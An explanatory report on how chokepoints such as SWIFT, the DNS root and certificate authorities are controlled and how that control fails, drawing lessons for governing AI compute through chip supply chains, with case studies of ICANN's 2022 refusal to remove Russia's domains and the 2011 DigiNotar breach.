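# What internet chokepoint governance teaches about controlling AI infrastructure bottlenecks

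## What a chokepoint is and how control over one fails

A chokepoint is a part of a system that many users must pass through, that few parties run, and that is hard to bypass. The internet has several, and the AI industry may too, but control over them does not always work the same way. If a browser maker loses confidence in a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites, it can stop trusting that authority worldwide with a software update. A government that bans chip sales to certain buyers, however, has to find out where the chips went to enforce the ban.

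Governments have begun to use computing power, or "compute", to influence AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites export controls on chips, large investments in domestic chipmaking, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies. This sort of control has a longer history on the internet, including failures, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from there and from international finance.

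### Three tests

SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to instruct each other to move money, passes all three tests. Many institutions depend on it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces its growth from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A single cooperative based near Brussels runs it. It is also hard to bypass, because a bank that leaves loses its link to all the banks that stay. A rival would need a better service and would have to persuade a great many banks to move at once. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and made it open its network to institutions it had turned away. More banks then joined, which increased dependence on it.

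Oil falls just short of being a chokepoint. Nearly every economy needs it, but many producers sell it, so a buyer refused by one can usually turn to another. Farrell and Newman conclude that the international oil market has "no single point of control".

The tests for a chokepoint are matters of degree, and the answer can depend on location. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of the internet traffic between continents, but when a ship's anchor cut two of them off the coast of Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

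A chokepoint can form without anyone planning it. Farrell and Newman explain that hubs form because newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and operators save money by routing traffic through a few places. This happened on the internet even though many people in the early 1990s thought it was immune to central control, since its protocols automatically send data around a blockage. Businesses built the hubs for efficiency and profit, and states later found that they could use them.

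### What a controller can do

Whoever controls a chokepoint can refuse service, watch what passes, or set conditions for passage.

The simplest of these powers is refusing access, which Farrell and Newman call the "chokepoint effect" because a party that loses access to a hub loses access to everything the hub connects. How well refusal works depends on where along the path someone applies it. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides the path of data into five phases: the source, the source's internet provider, the shared middle of the network, the recipient's provider, and the recipient. Early efforts against illegal material targeted sources, but these were large numbers of individuals who were hard to pressure one at a time. A Pennsylvania law instead targeted the recipient's provider. It let the state's attorney general obtain court orders requiring internet providers to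 block residents' access to sites with illegal pornography, wherever those sites were. Zittrain thought the law was technically clumsy and open to constitutional challenge, but expected that a refined version could succeed and that publishers fighting piracy would want it too.

*Governance by Infrastructure* (DeNardis and Musiani, 2014) describes a shift from governing the internet's infrastructure to governing through it, in which governments and companies use technical systems for political and economic purposes that the systems' designers never intended. Musiani illustrates DeNardis's idea with domain name seizures. Because the domain name system directs users to whole sites rather than individual files, an authority that uses it to stop one infringing file redirects every query for the site and cuts off access to the lawful pages too.

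Using a chokepoint to watch others is less visible than using it to cut them off, and sometimes more durable. Farrell and Newman call this the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. Before the First World War, British military planners could see where strategic goods were moving because Britain was at the centre of trade, finance and insurance. The United States later gained similar advantages from the internet companies and cables on its territory.

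A state may be able to collect data through a hub without being able to cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman argue that each power requires legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies suited to using it. The United States met both requirements for collecting data from internet companies, but it lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. In finance, the United States and its allies together could use SWIFT both to collect data and to cut countries off. The European Union had SWIFT on its own soil, but it had no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when its members agreed unanimously. So a hub often has two controllers, its operator and the state that can give the operator orders.

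The power to set conditions depends on the other two, because a condition means little unless the controller can detect and punish a breach. Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) documents how this worked against counterfeit goods. Mass protests in January 2012 defeated the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given intellectual property holders wide powers over websites, but informal agreements introduced many of its measures anyway. Tusikov examines eight such agreements, made between 2010 and 2013, that covered payments, advertising, search, domain names and online marketplaces. A site that sold counterfeits could lose its ability to take card payments, and it would have few replacements for Visa, MasterCard and PayPal, according to the abstract of the book's chapter *Revenue Chokepoints*. The agreements were nominally voluntary, but payment firms were reluctant until the City of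 London Police threatened them with money laundering charges, according to Bannerman's (2019) review of *Chokepoints*.

Setting conditions on access also makes a chokepoint useful in negotiation, because a controller that has already cut someone off has less left to bargain with. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a situation in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

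### Four kinds of failure

**Capture** happens when the body that runs a chokepoint comes to serve a party it should constrain, or a purpose outside its mandate. In Tusikov's study, for example, payment firms whose business was moving money cut off websites at the request of rights holders, without a court order. A case counts as capture if the controller itself knowingly gives the order for an end that is not its own. People will disagree about what the controller's job is, so someone who thinks payment firms have a duty to keep counterfeiters out will see ordinary enforcement here. Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint* (2026) argues that attempts at capture are "relentless" once a chokepoint exists, because the reward for holding it keeps growing. This argument is based on incentives, and the article gives no rate at which such attempts succeed.

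**Compromise** happens when an outsider gains use of the controller's powers without its consent. Farrell and Newman report that the US National Security Agency did this to Google when it tapped the links the company used to synchronise data between countries, without the company's knowledge. The agency also collected traffic through the telephone company AT&T, but that was capture because AT&T cooperated. Both companies' customers lost privacy in much the same way, but the remedies differ, because better encryption can keep out an intruder but does little when the operator provides access willingly.

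**Fragmentation** happens when states or groups build and use a separate system outside the chokepoint. In the early twentieth century, when Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, Germany tried to bypass them by developing wireless. The test for fragmentation is whether the excluded party still needs what the controller supplies. If a substitute works well enough, the controller can no longer monitor that party or block it by denying access.

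**Leakage** happens when restricted parties get what is controlled through another route while the control stays in place. For example, a dealer in a permitted country may buy advanced chips and pass them to a buyer whom the rules exclude, which export officials call diversion. Unlike in fragmentation, the restricted party still wants the controlled product itself and depends on it, so there is some chance of tightening the control later.

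One failure can lead to another, often starting with heavy use of the power to refuse access. When Western governments threatened in 2014 to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", since sanctions pushed other countries towards payment systems of their own. According to Farrell and Newman, a US decision to bar the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from American supply chains appears to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They expect users to stay with a hub only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. They also think allies could do more damage by leaving than adversaries could, because allies are more likely to control important hubs already or to be able to build credible alternatives.

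### Why compute looks governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on these four properties by judgement rather than measurement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
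|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. Sastry and colleagues describe one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems draw about 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. Buildings that need that much power require permits and grid connections, and most show up in satellite images, though an owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs the operator to monitor its customers and report on them,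 which raises privacy objections. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly judge that AI projects are probably easy to see as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and warn that this could change.

A thing is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. This is hard to do with a published algorithm, because two people can run it at once and deleting the original does nothing to the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is easier to control because it can do only so much work at a time and whoever has it can unplug it. But Sastry and colleagues attribute this ability to whoever possesses the chip, which after a sale is the buyer. A cloud company that rents out its chips can still end a customer's access, while a manufacturer that has shipped them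 ordinarily cannot, which is why the government in the opening example has to search for the chips.

Quantifiability is the simplest property. Inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of data transfer to other chips, so a rule can set a threshold. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may try.

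Concentration supports the other three because a regulator has to deal with only a few firms. It also affects how hard the chokepoint is to bypass. The most advanced chipmaking machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them cannot quickly build its own.

None of the four properties guarantees that people will keep needing so much compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware erode any fixed limit, and that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. In *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cites reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built an effective model with far less compute than was usual. If capable systems come to need much less compute, it could stop being a chokepoint even if it remains easy to count.

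### From chipmaking machines to hosted models

The supply chain starts with ASML, a Dutch company that supplies every manufacturer of AI chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. According to the OECD, whose market shares date mostly from 2024 and 2025, no other firm sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that the newest chips require. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips that design companies order from outside manufacturers. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. SK Hynix has over half of that market. Nvidia designs more than 80 per cent of the graphics processors used for AI and has other companies make them. The chips go into data centres, many of which belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three companies rent computing power to AI developers and together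 hold over 60 per cent of the world cloud market. A developer can keep a trained model on servers it controls and sell access, or publish the model's trained parameters, called open weights, on a hosting site from which anyone can download and run it. The site can remove its own copy, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working.

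## The DNS root and the refusal to cut off Russia

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as icann.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The root, at the top of the system, is a list of every top-level domain (.com, .org, .ru and so on) and the servers that hold each one's records. If a top-level domain is removed from the list, every name under it soon stops working for anyone who relies on the list. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, maintains the list. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains, and ICANN refused.

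### How a lookup works

When someone types icann.org into a browser, the lookup runs in four steps:

1. The computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names on users' behalf. An internet provider usually runs it, though many people use a public one such as Google's.
2. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the .org servers.
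3. The resolver queries a .org server, which returns the addresses of the servers holding icann.org's own records.
4. One of those servers returns 192.0.43.7. The resolver passes this to the browser, which connects.

The resolver stores each answer for a set time, about two days for answers from the root, so most lookups never reach a root server.

Each level of the DNS is responsible only for the level below it. *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) traces this design to the early 1980s, when a single office kept the official list of every computer's name and the network was outgrowing it. In 1982 the engineers Jon Postel and Zaw-Sing Su defined a domain as "a region of jurisdiction for name assignment". Whoever ran a domain could then manage the names inside it without asking a central office.

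### How the list changes

A change to a top-level domain's entry in the root starts with the organisation that runs the domain. If the manager of .ru moves a server, it sends the new address to the ICANN staff who perform the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. They check that the request comes from the authorised party in that country and that the server works, then update the root database. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, builds a new root file from the database, signs it and distributes it, under an agreement with the US Commerce Department. Twelve organisations, including universities, companies and government agencies, copy the file to the root servers and answer queries from it.

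The signatures let a resolver detect forged data. Verisign signs the file with a working key, and ICANN signs the working key with a master key, which *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) calls the "single trust anchor" of the whole scheme. ICANN uses the master key only at public ceremonies, such as one in El Segundo, California (Branscombe, 2026, *Key change*). Auditors have found no exceptions in ICANN's handling of the key sixteen times in a row (IANA, 2026).

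Each of the thirteen root server addresses, labelled A to M, now leads to a cluster of machines spread around the world. In a comment on CircleID's *ICANN’s Ultimate Demise?*, the engineer Karl Auerbach recalled that the operators introduced the clusters without ICANN's consent. He knew of no contract that would let ICANN give the operators orders.

### Postel's redirection of the root servers

In January 1998, before ICANN existed, Postel ran IANA from the University of Southern California. Network Solutions, a Virginia company under contract to the US government, ran root server A, and the other twelve root servers copied the list from it. On 28 January, Postel emailed the operators of eight of the twelve and asked them to copy the list from his machine instead. All eight switched, according to the Internet Hall of Fame. His machine held an exact copy of the list, so users noticed nothing.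 On 3 February, he told the operators to switch back.

The US government was about to publish a plan for reorganising the domain name system, and Postel told the press that he was testing whether a new organisation could take over the root without interrupting service. In *Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*, a Los Angeles Times interview later that February, he said that Network Solutions was due to become one competitor among many and should not keep running such an essential machine. Dave Crocker, another internet engineer, later gave a more defensive reason, saying that Network Solutions might "go rogue" with the master copy and that Postel needed to know the others could route around it.

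Others saw the switch as a challenge to Washington. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the emails that Postel had sent him. In the email that started the switch, Postel announced a "small step" towards IANA editing and publishing the root itself, and did not mention a test or a return to the old arrangement. Simon also had a taped interview in which Ira Magaziner, the White House official in charge of the plan, recalled that Postel had proposed the word "test" on the telephone to save face.

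Magaziner was Postel's opponent in the dispute, so his memory is weak evidence on its own. The email is stronger evidence because Postel wrote it before anyone had objected. It fits a political act better than a pure test, although Postel may well have also wanted to learn whether the mechanism worked. Crocker's version has less support, since Simon knew of no document showing that Network Solutions was about to break away, and Postel did not mention the possibility in his press statement.

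Postel had no legal power over any of the operators, yet all those he asked complied. He told the Los Angeles Times that the universities would do whatever IANA said, that the government agencies might do what the government said, and that nobody knew what Network Solutions would do. But Postel himself was subject to US government pressure, and he reversed the change after officials threatened him.

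### The end of US oversight

ICANN took over the IANA functions soon after its creation in 1998, under a contract with the Commerce Department, whose officials approved each change to the root before publication. The department guarded this role, once announcing, to ICANN's dismay, that only US companies could compete for the contract (Managing IP, *Internet management to stay in US hands*).

The contract expired at midnight on 30 September 2016. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that a Texas judge rejected a last-minute challenge from four state attorneys general that afternoon. Opponents argued that the root file was US property and that the government could not give it away without Congress's approval. Stephen Miller, an ally of Donald Trump, warned that China and Russia would gain influence over the internet. ICANN now answers to a community of businesses,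 registries, governments and users, but it is still a California corporation, and Verisign still publishes the root under its agreement with the Commerce Department.

Neither the department nor ICANN had ever removed a country's domain because of a war. Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space* lists Afghanistan, Iraq, the former Yugoslavia, Libya and Sudan as countries whose domains they left alone during conflicts.

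### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. He asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily, to help revoke the security certificates of websites under them, and to shut down four root server machines in Moscow and Saint Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members. He argued that Russian websites spread the propaganda that had made the war possible, and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were preventing people and government from communicating.

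Marby refused on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his reply that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and would stay neutral "regardless of the provocations". He added that other companies issue the certificates and that independent operators maintain the root servers, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. His answer about the servers was incomplete because ICANN ran root servers in Russia itself and could conceivably have switched them off alone, as David Conrad, formerly its chief technology officer, pointed out. But Conrad (2022), in *Ukraine request yikes*, also explained that this would achieve little because Russian resolvers would turn to other operators' root servers and get their answers slightly later.

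### Was ICANN right to refuse?

Marby mainly argued that ICANN lacked the mandate. For country domains, its staff mostly confirm requests from the country concerned, and no policy lets one country ask for changes to another's domain. IANA's current rules, *Revocation of a country-code top-level domain* (January 2026), let it step in only if a domain's manager threatens the stability of the DNS or fails at basic duties such as keeping its servers running. IANA has no role in judging "equity, justice, honesty". The manager must have a chance to fix the problem, and an applicant must normally propose a successor who will keep existing registrations working. So even a successful revocation would have given .ru a new manager and left its websites online.

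That settles what ICANN's staff could properly do in 2022, but leaves open what the rules should be. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposed the request, thought it might be possible to transfer .ru to a new manager on the grounds that the Russian state had misused the domain. ICANN's members would first have to change the policy, and managers of other country domains might resist a rule that could later apply to them. If ICANN had acted without that change, it would have been a case of capture, however good the cause, because ICANN would have knowingly used the root for a purpose outside its mandate.

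The argument from harm to civilians is stronger against some of Ukraine's demands than others. The Internet Governance Project warned that isolating Russians would cut them off from independent news and so help Vladimir Putin. Fedorov's request that RIPE NCC withdraw Russian networks' internet addresses would have had that effect. Removing .ru from the root would not have stopped a Russian reader from opening a foreign site. But it would have cut off service for the government and for others who relied on .ru names working outside Russia: exporters, emigrants, families using Russian email addresses, and Russian critics of the war whose sites were under .ru.

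Marby also predicted "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. The reasoning is sound, because every government that might quarrel with the West would learn that its domain depended on Western goodwill, and would have a reason to build a substitute. But nobody can check the prediction, since no country has lost its domain this way, and ICANN has an interest in making it. Andrew Sullivan, the head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, said that disconnecting another country is as wrong as a government disconnecting its own.

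Critics of the request also said that it would not work. The Internet Governance Project argued that Russia's troops and Putin's aims had made the invasion possible, that Russia was losing the propaganda war anyway, and that Ukrainian networks could block Russian traffic themselves. Conrad noted that Russia had been testing how to run its networks while disconnected and probably had its own equivalents of the root servers. These points are persuasive about effects inside Russia, but abroad, .ru names would have failed within about two days as resolvers' stored answers expired. Opponents can consistently say that removal would do nothing and that it would be devastating only if the harm falls mostly outside Russia. It probably would have, which counts against the request because Fedorov's main target was propaganda. Much of the audience for that propaganda was inside Russia, and the state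 broadcaster RT reached foreigners at rt.com, which the request did not cover.

The better case for sanctions is economic. Western governments were already excluding Russian banks from SWIFT, which also hurt ordinary people and encouraged Russia to build substitutes. Losing domain names that worked abroad would have put similar pressure on Russian companies, and a temporary revocation would have left something to bargain with. Neutrality also had a downside for Ukrainians. *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation’s access* (Teelucksingh, 2022) quotes a message Oksana Prykhodko wrote from Kyiv, under bombardment, saying that Ukraine's digital infrastructure had received no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. But governments with legal authority over SWIFT decided to exclude the Russian banks, and they could answer to their voters for it. Fedorov was asking a non-profit's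 chief executive to impose a sanction that no government had ordered. ICANN was right to refuse, even if sanctions on .ru would have been justified.

### Why the power is fragile

ICANN can remove a domain from its list of top-level domains, but it can't make anyone use the list. A resolver's operator chooses where it looks up top-level domains, and the thirteen root servers are only the default. If ICANN removed .ru, an operator could enter the addresses of the .ru servers by hand, and customers would notice no difference. Operators in Russia would certainly do this, and the government was preparing a national DNS. Some foreign providers with customers who trade with Russia would probably do it too.

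Nearly everyone uses ICANN's root because everyone else does. If two roots listed different owners for the same name, a link or an email address would lead to different places depending on the reader's provider. Auerbach argued in his CircleID comment that competing roots can coexist if they agree on the contents of every domain they share. Conrad replied that every attempt at competing roots had failed. The failures Conrad cites are good evidence that people won't leave a root that lists everything they need. They are weaker evidence that people would stay with a root that had just dropped a large country, because the missing domain would give them a reason to switch.

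The signatures, added in 2010, strengthen central control of the root. In 1998 Postel could have altered the list on his machine, and the eight servers would have passed on the changes. A resolver that checks signatures would now reject an altered list, unless its operator had set it to trust a different key or make an exception. Unaltered copies can come from anywhere, and some resolvers keep their own instead of querying the root servers. ICANN therefore has firm control over what counts as the official root, but it relies on operators' consent to follow it.

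### What a US order could compel

Conrad said that no third party could get .ru revoked, except through a court or executive order from the United States. Such orders already work on names under .com. Beecher (2026), in *New DNS vulnerability*, dates the Justice Department's seizures of .com names to 2012 and counts 1,000 more in July 2026, from sites streaming World Cup matches. That month a Texas court also suspended the .com name of a Dutch pornography site with no business presence in Texas. Conrad explained that Verisign, which runs .com, carried out the suspension, so moving to a foreign seller of domain names would not have helped. The site would have needed a name under a top-level domain run from outside the United States.

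Courts have been more cautious about seizing a whole country's domain. People holding judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks tried to collect by seizing its domain, .ir. Rosenzweig, in *Seizing Iran's Domain Name*, sympathised with the victims but warned that their success would reinforce a growing belief that the United States was not a neutral custodian of the network. A federal court in Washington ruled in November 2014 that the domain could not be seized. Because the case concerned creditors seeking property, it did not settle whether a president could order ICANN to remove a domain as a sanction.

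If an order did survive in court, it would reach ICANN in California, Verisign in Virginia and the master key, which ICANN stores in the United States. It would also reach the three root servers that belong to NASA, the Defense Department and the US Army. Control over these would be enough to take a country off the official list. Root server operators abroad could keep serving the old list only until its signatures expired, but resolver operators abroad could ignore the order indefinitely.

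The fear of such an order came up in a dispute in March 2026, when ICANN's board was considering a plan for a council that could remove root server operators, a power no institution now has. Michael Palage, a lawyer who wrote the CircleID article, warned that threatening the US military's root servers could provoke President Trump to reclaim the IANA functions by executive order. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, replied that the root servers are global infrastructure, that the US share is a historical leftover, and that describing them as national assets encourages China, India and Russia to demand their own.

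### The new root key

ICANN's dependence on resolver operators is clearest when it replaces the master key. Every resolver that checks signatures holds a copy of the key's public half. If ICANN starts signing with a new key that a resolver doesn't have, lookups through that resolver fail.

ICANN therefore published the new key, KSK-2024, in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. Most resolvers add a new key automatically after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) found that over 95 per cent of the resolvers that report their keys had the new one after some 500 days. Many resolvers don't report, so the true share is uncertain. In 2017, before the first key replacement, the reports were so contradictory that ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and operators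 who had not updated.

ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key to be revoked on 11 January 2027 and removed from the root on 22 March.

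### The dispute over .su

The Soviet Union received .su in September 1990 and dissolved the following year. The domain still has more than 100,000 names, and Russian organisations run it. ICANN ties country domains to a list of two-letter country codes kept by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and in 2022 it adopted a policy for retiring domains whose codes are removed from the list. The default period for winding one down is five years.

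In February 2025 ICANN privately told RosNIIROS, the .su registry, that it planned to retire the domain by 2030, according to a Domain Name Wire report that Domain Incite relayed. CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union’s Domain* describes this as formal notice, but ICANN's chief executive, Kurt Lindqvist, said in March 2025 that ICANN had sent no formal notice and had no timeline for doing so. RosNIIROS's *Statement on .SU ccTLD status* (2025) also denied receiving any notification.

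The registry has a good argument for keeping .su under ICANN's own rules. ISO took SU off its main list in the 1990s but has since "exceptionally reserved" the code, a status it shares with UK and EU. ICANN's *The lives of country code domains*, written when ICANN considered .su marked for retirement, named exceptional reservation as one of the ways to save it. In April 2025 the ICANN body that represents country domains advised that the retirement policy applies only when ISO removes a code from both the main list and the reserved list. Murphy (2025) concluded in *The Soviet Union might be safe after all* that .su looked safer and that ICANN might avoid a damaging confrontation with Russia. Even if ICANN removed .su, it might keep working, because ICANN can't compel the Russian company that operates the domain's servers to stop answering queries.

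Meanwhile, Russia is tightening its own control. Since 1 September 2026, anyone registering or renewing a .su name has had to prove their identity to the Russian state. Meduza's *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide* (2026) reports on draft rules that would go further and also cover .ru and .рф. The digital ministry would replace the domains' coordination centre in setting rules for the companies that register names, with the approval of the Federal Security Service. Those companies would have to suspend a name immediately if the internet censor or the security agencies ordered it. If a company failed to respond within three hours, the operator of the top-level domain could suspend the name instead. A suspended name stops working worldwide, whereas an ordinary Russian block hides a site only from readers in Russia.

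## Certificate authorities after the DigiNotar break-in

The domain name system gives a browser the address of a website, but anyone who controls the network in between can send the browser to an impostor. Certificates are meant to let the browser detect the impostor. Each one is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and someone used a false certificate from it to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers now require authorities to publish the certificates they sign, and stop trusting authorities that keep breaking the rules.

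### How a browser checks a website

Obtaining and checking a certificate takes four steps:

1. The website's owner creates two linked keys. The private key stays on the server, and the public key goes to anyone who connects.
2. The owner asks an authority for a certificate. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular entry in its DNS records, and then signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date.
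3. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate. The browser checks the name, the dates and the signature. The signer is usually an intermediate authority with a certificate of its own from a root authority, so the browser follows the signatures up to the root.
4. The browser looks for that root in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts. If the root is there and the server proves that it holds the private key, the browser opens an encrypted connection. Otherwise it shows a warning.

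ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in *Operation Black Tulip*, its paper on the break-in, that a browser in 2011 trusted about 600 certificate authorities. The browser would accept a certificate for any website from any of them. Even if Google chose its own authority carefully, a browser would still accept a google.com certificate from the most careless one on the list. Websites therefore had little reason to pay for a careful authority.

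Simple arithmetic shows how this risk grows. Suppose a browser trusts *n* authorities, and each has the same probability *p* of suffering a breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 100 authorities has a 1 per cent risk of being broken into, the chance that at least one will be is about 63 per cent. With 600 authorities it is 99.8 per cent, and even if each one's risk falls to 0.1 per cent, it is still 45 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because the risk per authority is a guess, some authorities are much more secure than others, and one intruder may attack several. But when each authority's risk is small, halving the number of authorities helps about as much as halving each one's risk.

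To read someone's email, an attacker with a false certificate also has to redirect the victim's traffic, which is easiest for a government or an internet provider.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for ordinary websites and issued them for Dutch government services. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), and a final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012).

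The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software, on 17 June 2011, and on 1 July reached the part of the network with the eight servers that managed certificates. The eight servers were in a physically secure room, but a single weak password gave access to all of them. Signing a certificate also required a key inside a separate hardware device, which staff unlocked with smartcards. DigiNotar could not say when staff had unlocked the devices, but some of the servers were signing routine lists automatically, so their keys must have been unlocked. ENISA noted that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year.

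The intruder first tried to sign false certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. One certificate from that day covered every address ending in google.com. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test, which then found certificates that did not match the office records. By 27 July it had revoked more than 300 certificates. It believed it had contained the problem and did not promptly tell its customers or the government.

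Revocation did not stop the fraudulent google.com certificate because DigiNotar had not detected it. A browser could check a certificate by sending its serial number to DigiNotar's status server, but the server returned "good" for any number it had no record of, as the technical standard specified.

Mass use of the certificate began on 4 August. Fox-IT thought the attacker had most likely planted false answers in resolvers' stored records, sending people looking for Google to the attacker's machine. The attacker could then read their email, copy the cookies that kept them logged in, and reset their passwords on other services.

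On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Google had programmed the browser to make an extra check on Google's own certificates. A false certificate for a site without that protection would have triggered no warning. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate the next evening, seven weeks after the intruder had made it.

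Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, with names including Facebook, Skype, the anonymity network Tor, the CIA and Mossad. There may have been more, since the logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them. Several traces led to Iran, including an IP address the intruder revealed by connecting once without a proxy. This is good evidence of where the intruder was, but it does not establish who gave the orders.

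### What the 300,000 addresses show

The best-known figure from the case, about 300,000 victims in Iran, comes from the status server's records, which show that browsers at 298,140 internet addresses checked the google.com certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues report that 95 per cent of the requests came from Iranian addresses. Prins had earlier put the Iranian share of addresses above 99 per cent. The addresses outside Iran were mostly proxies and other relays, which people in Iran may have been using to hide their location.

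The records are good evidence of where the attack took place and how broad it was. The requests came through 143 separate networks, which does not suggest a short list of targets. The records are much weaker evidence of how many people the attack affected, because a whole office can share one address, one person can use several, and older browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the server a request. ENISA added that the attacker could have blocked or faked requests. The true number could therefore be well above or below 300,000, and the records don't show whose email the attacker read. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* praised Fox-IT's speed but pointed readers to Cem Paya's analysis, which set out the biases in the data.

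### Removal and bankruptcy

DigiNotar had clearly been compromised, and because it could not list everything the intruder had signed, browser makers had to stop trusting all its certificates, including the genuine ones. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and a director acting for the state took over operations. Most browser makers that had not yet removed DigiNotar then did so. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

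Even a small authority was difficult to remove. In the Mozilla bug report *Dutch govt and diginotar refuse to revoke compromised CA certs via OCSP*, the user ebosman described a press conference at which the minister Piet Hein Donner said he had persuaded Microsoft to delay its update to limit the damage to automated systems. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. The tax administration kept some of its certificates even longer, after adding other security measures and accepting the remaining risk.

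A larger authority than DigiNotar might have survived the break-in. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market, suffered a similar attack in March 2011, and Fox-IT found that the intruder had left the same signature text at both companies. Browser makers kept Comodo on their lists of trusted authorities. ENISA thought that authorities of that size were arguably too large to fail.

### How Certificate Transparency works

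For seven weeks, Google had no way to learn that DigiNotar's systems had signed a certificate in its name. The break-in prompted engineers to introduce Certificate Transparency, which makes such certificates public. It works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final copy to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its records, usually within 24 hours.
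3. The authority places the timestamps inside the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it carries timestamps from enough logs that the browser trusts.
5. Website owners, or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates that they did not request.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce Certificate Transparency. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two timestamps, or three for certificates valid for more than 180 days.

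The logs are append-only, meaning that an operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without detection. Each log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. The operator's software turns each certificate into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the certificate. It then combines the hashes in pairs to make new hashes, and repeats this until only one is left, which the operator signs. Changing any old entry would change this final hash. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

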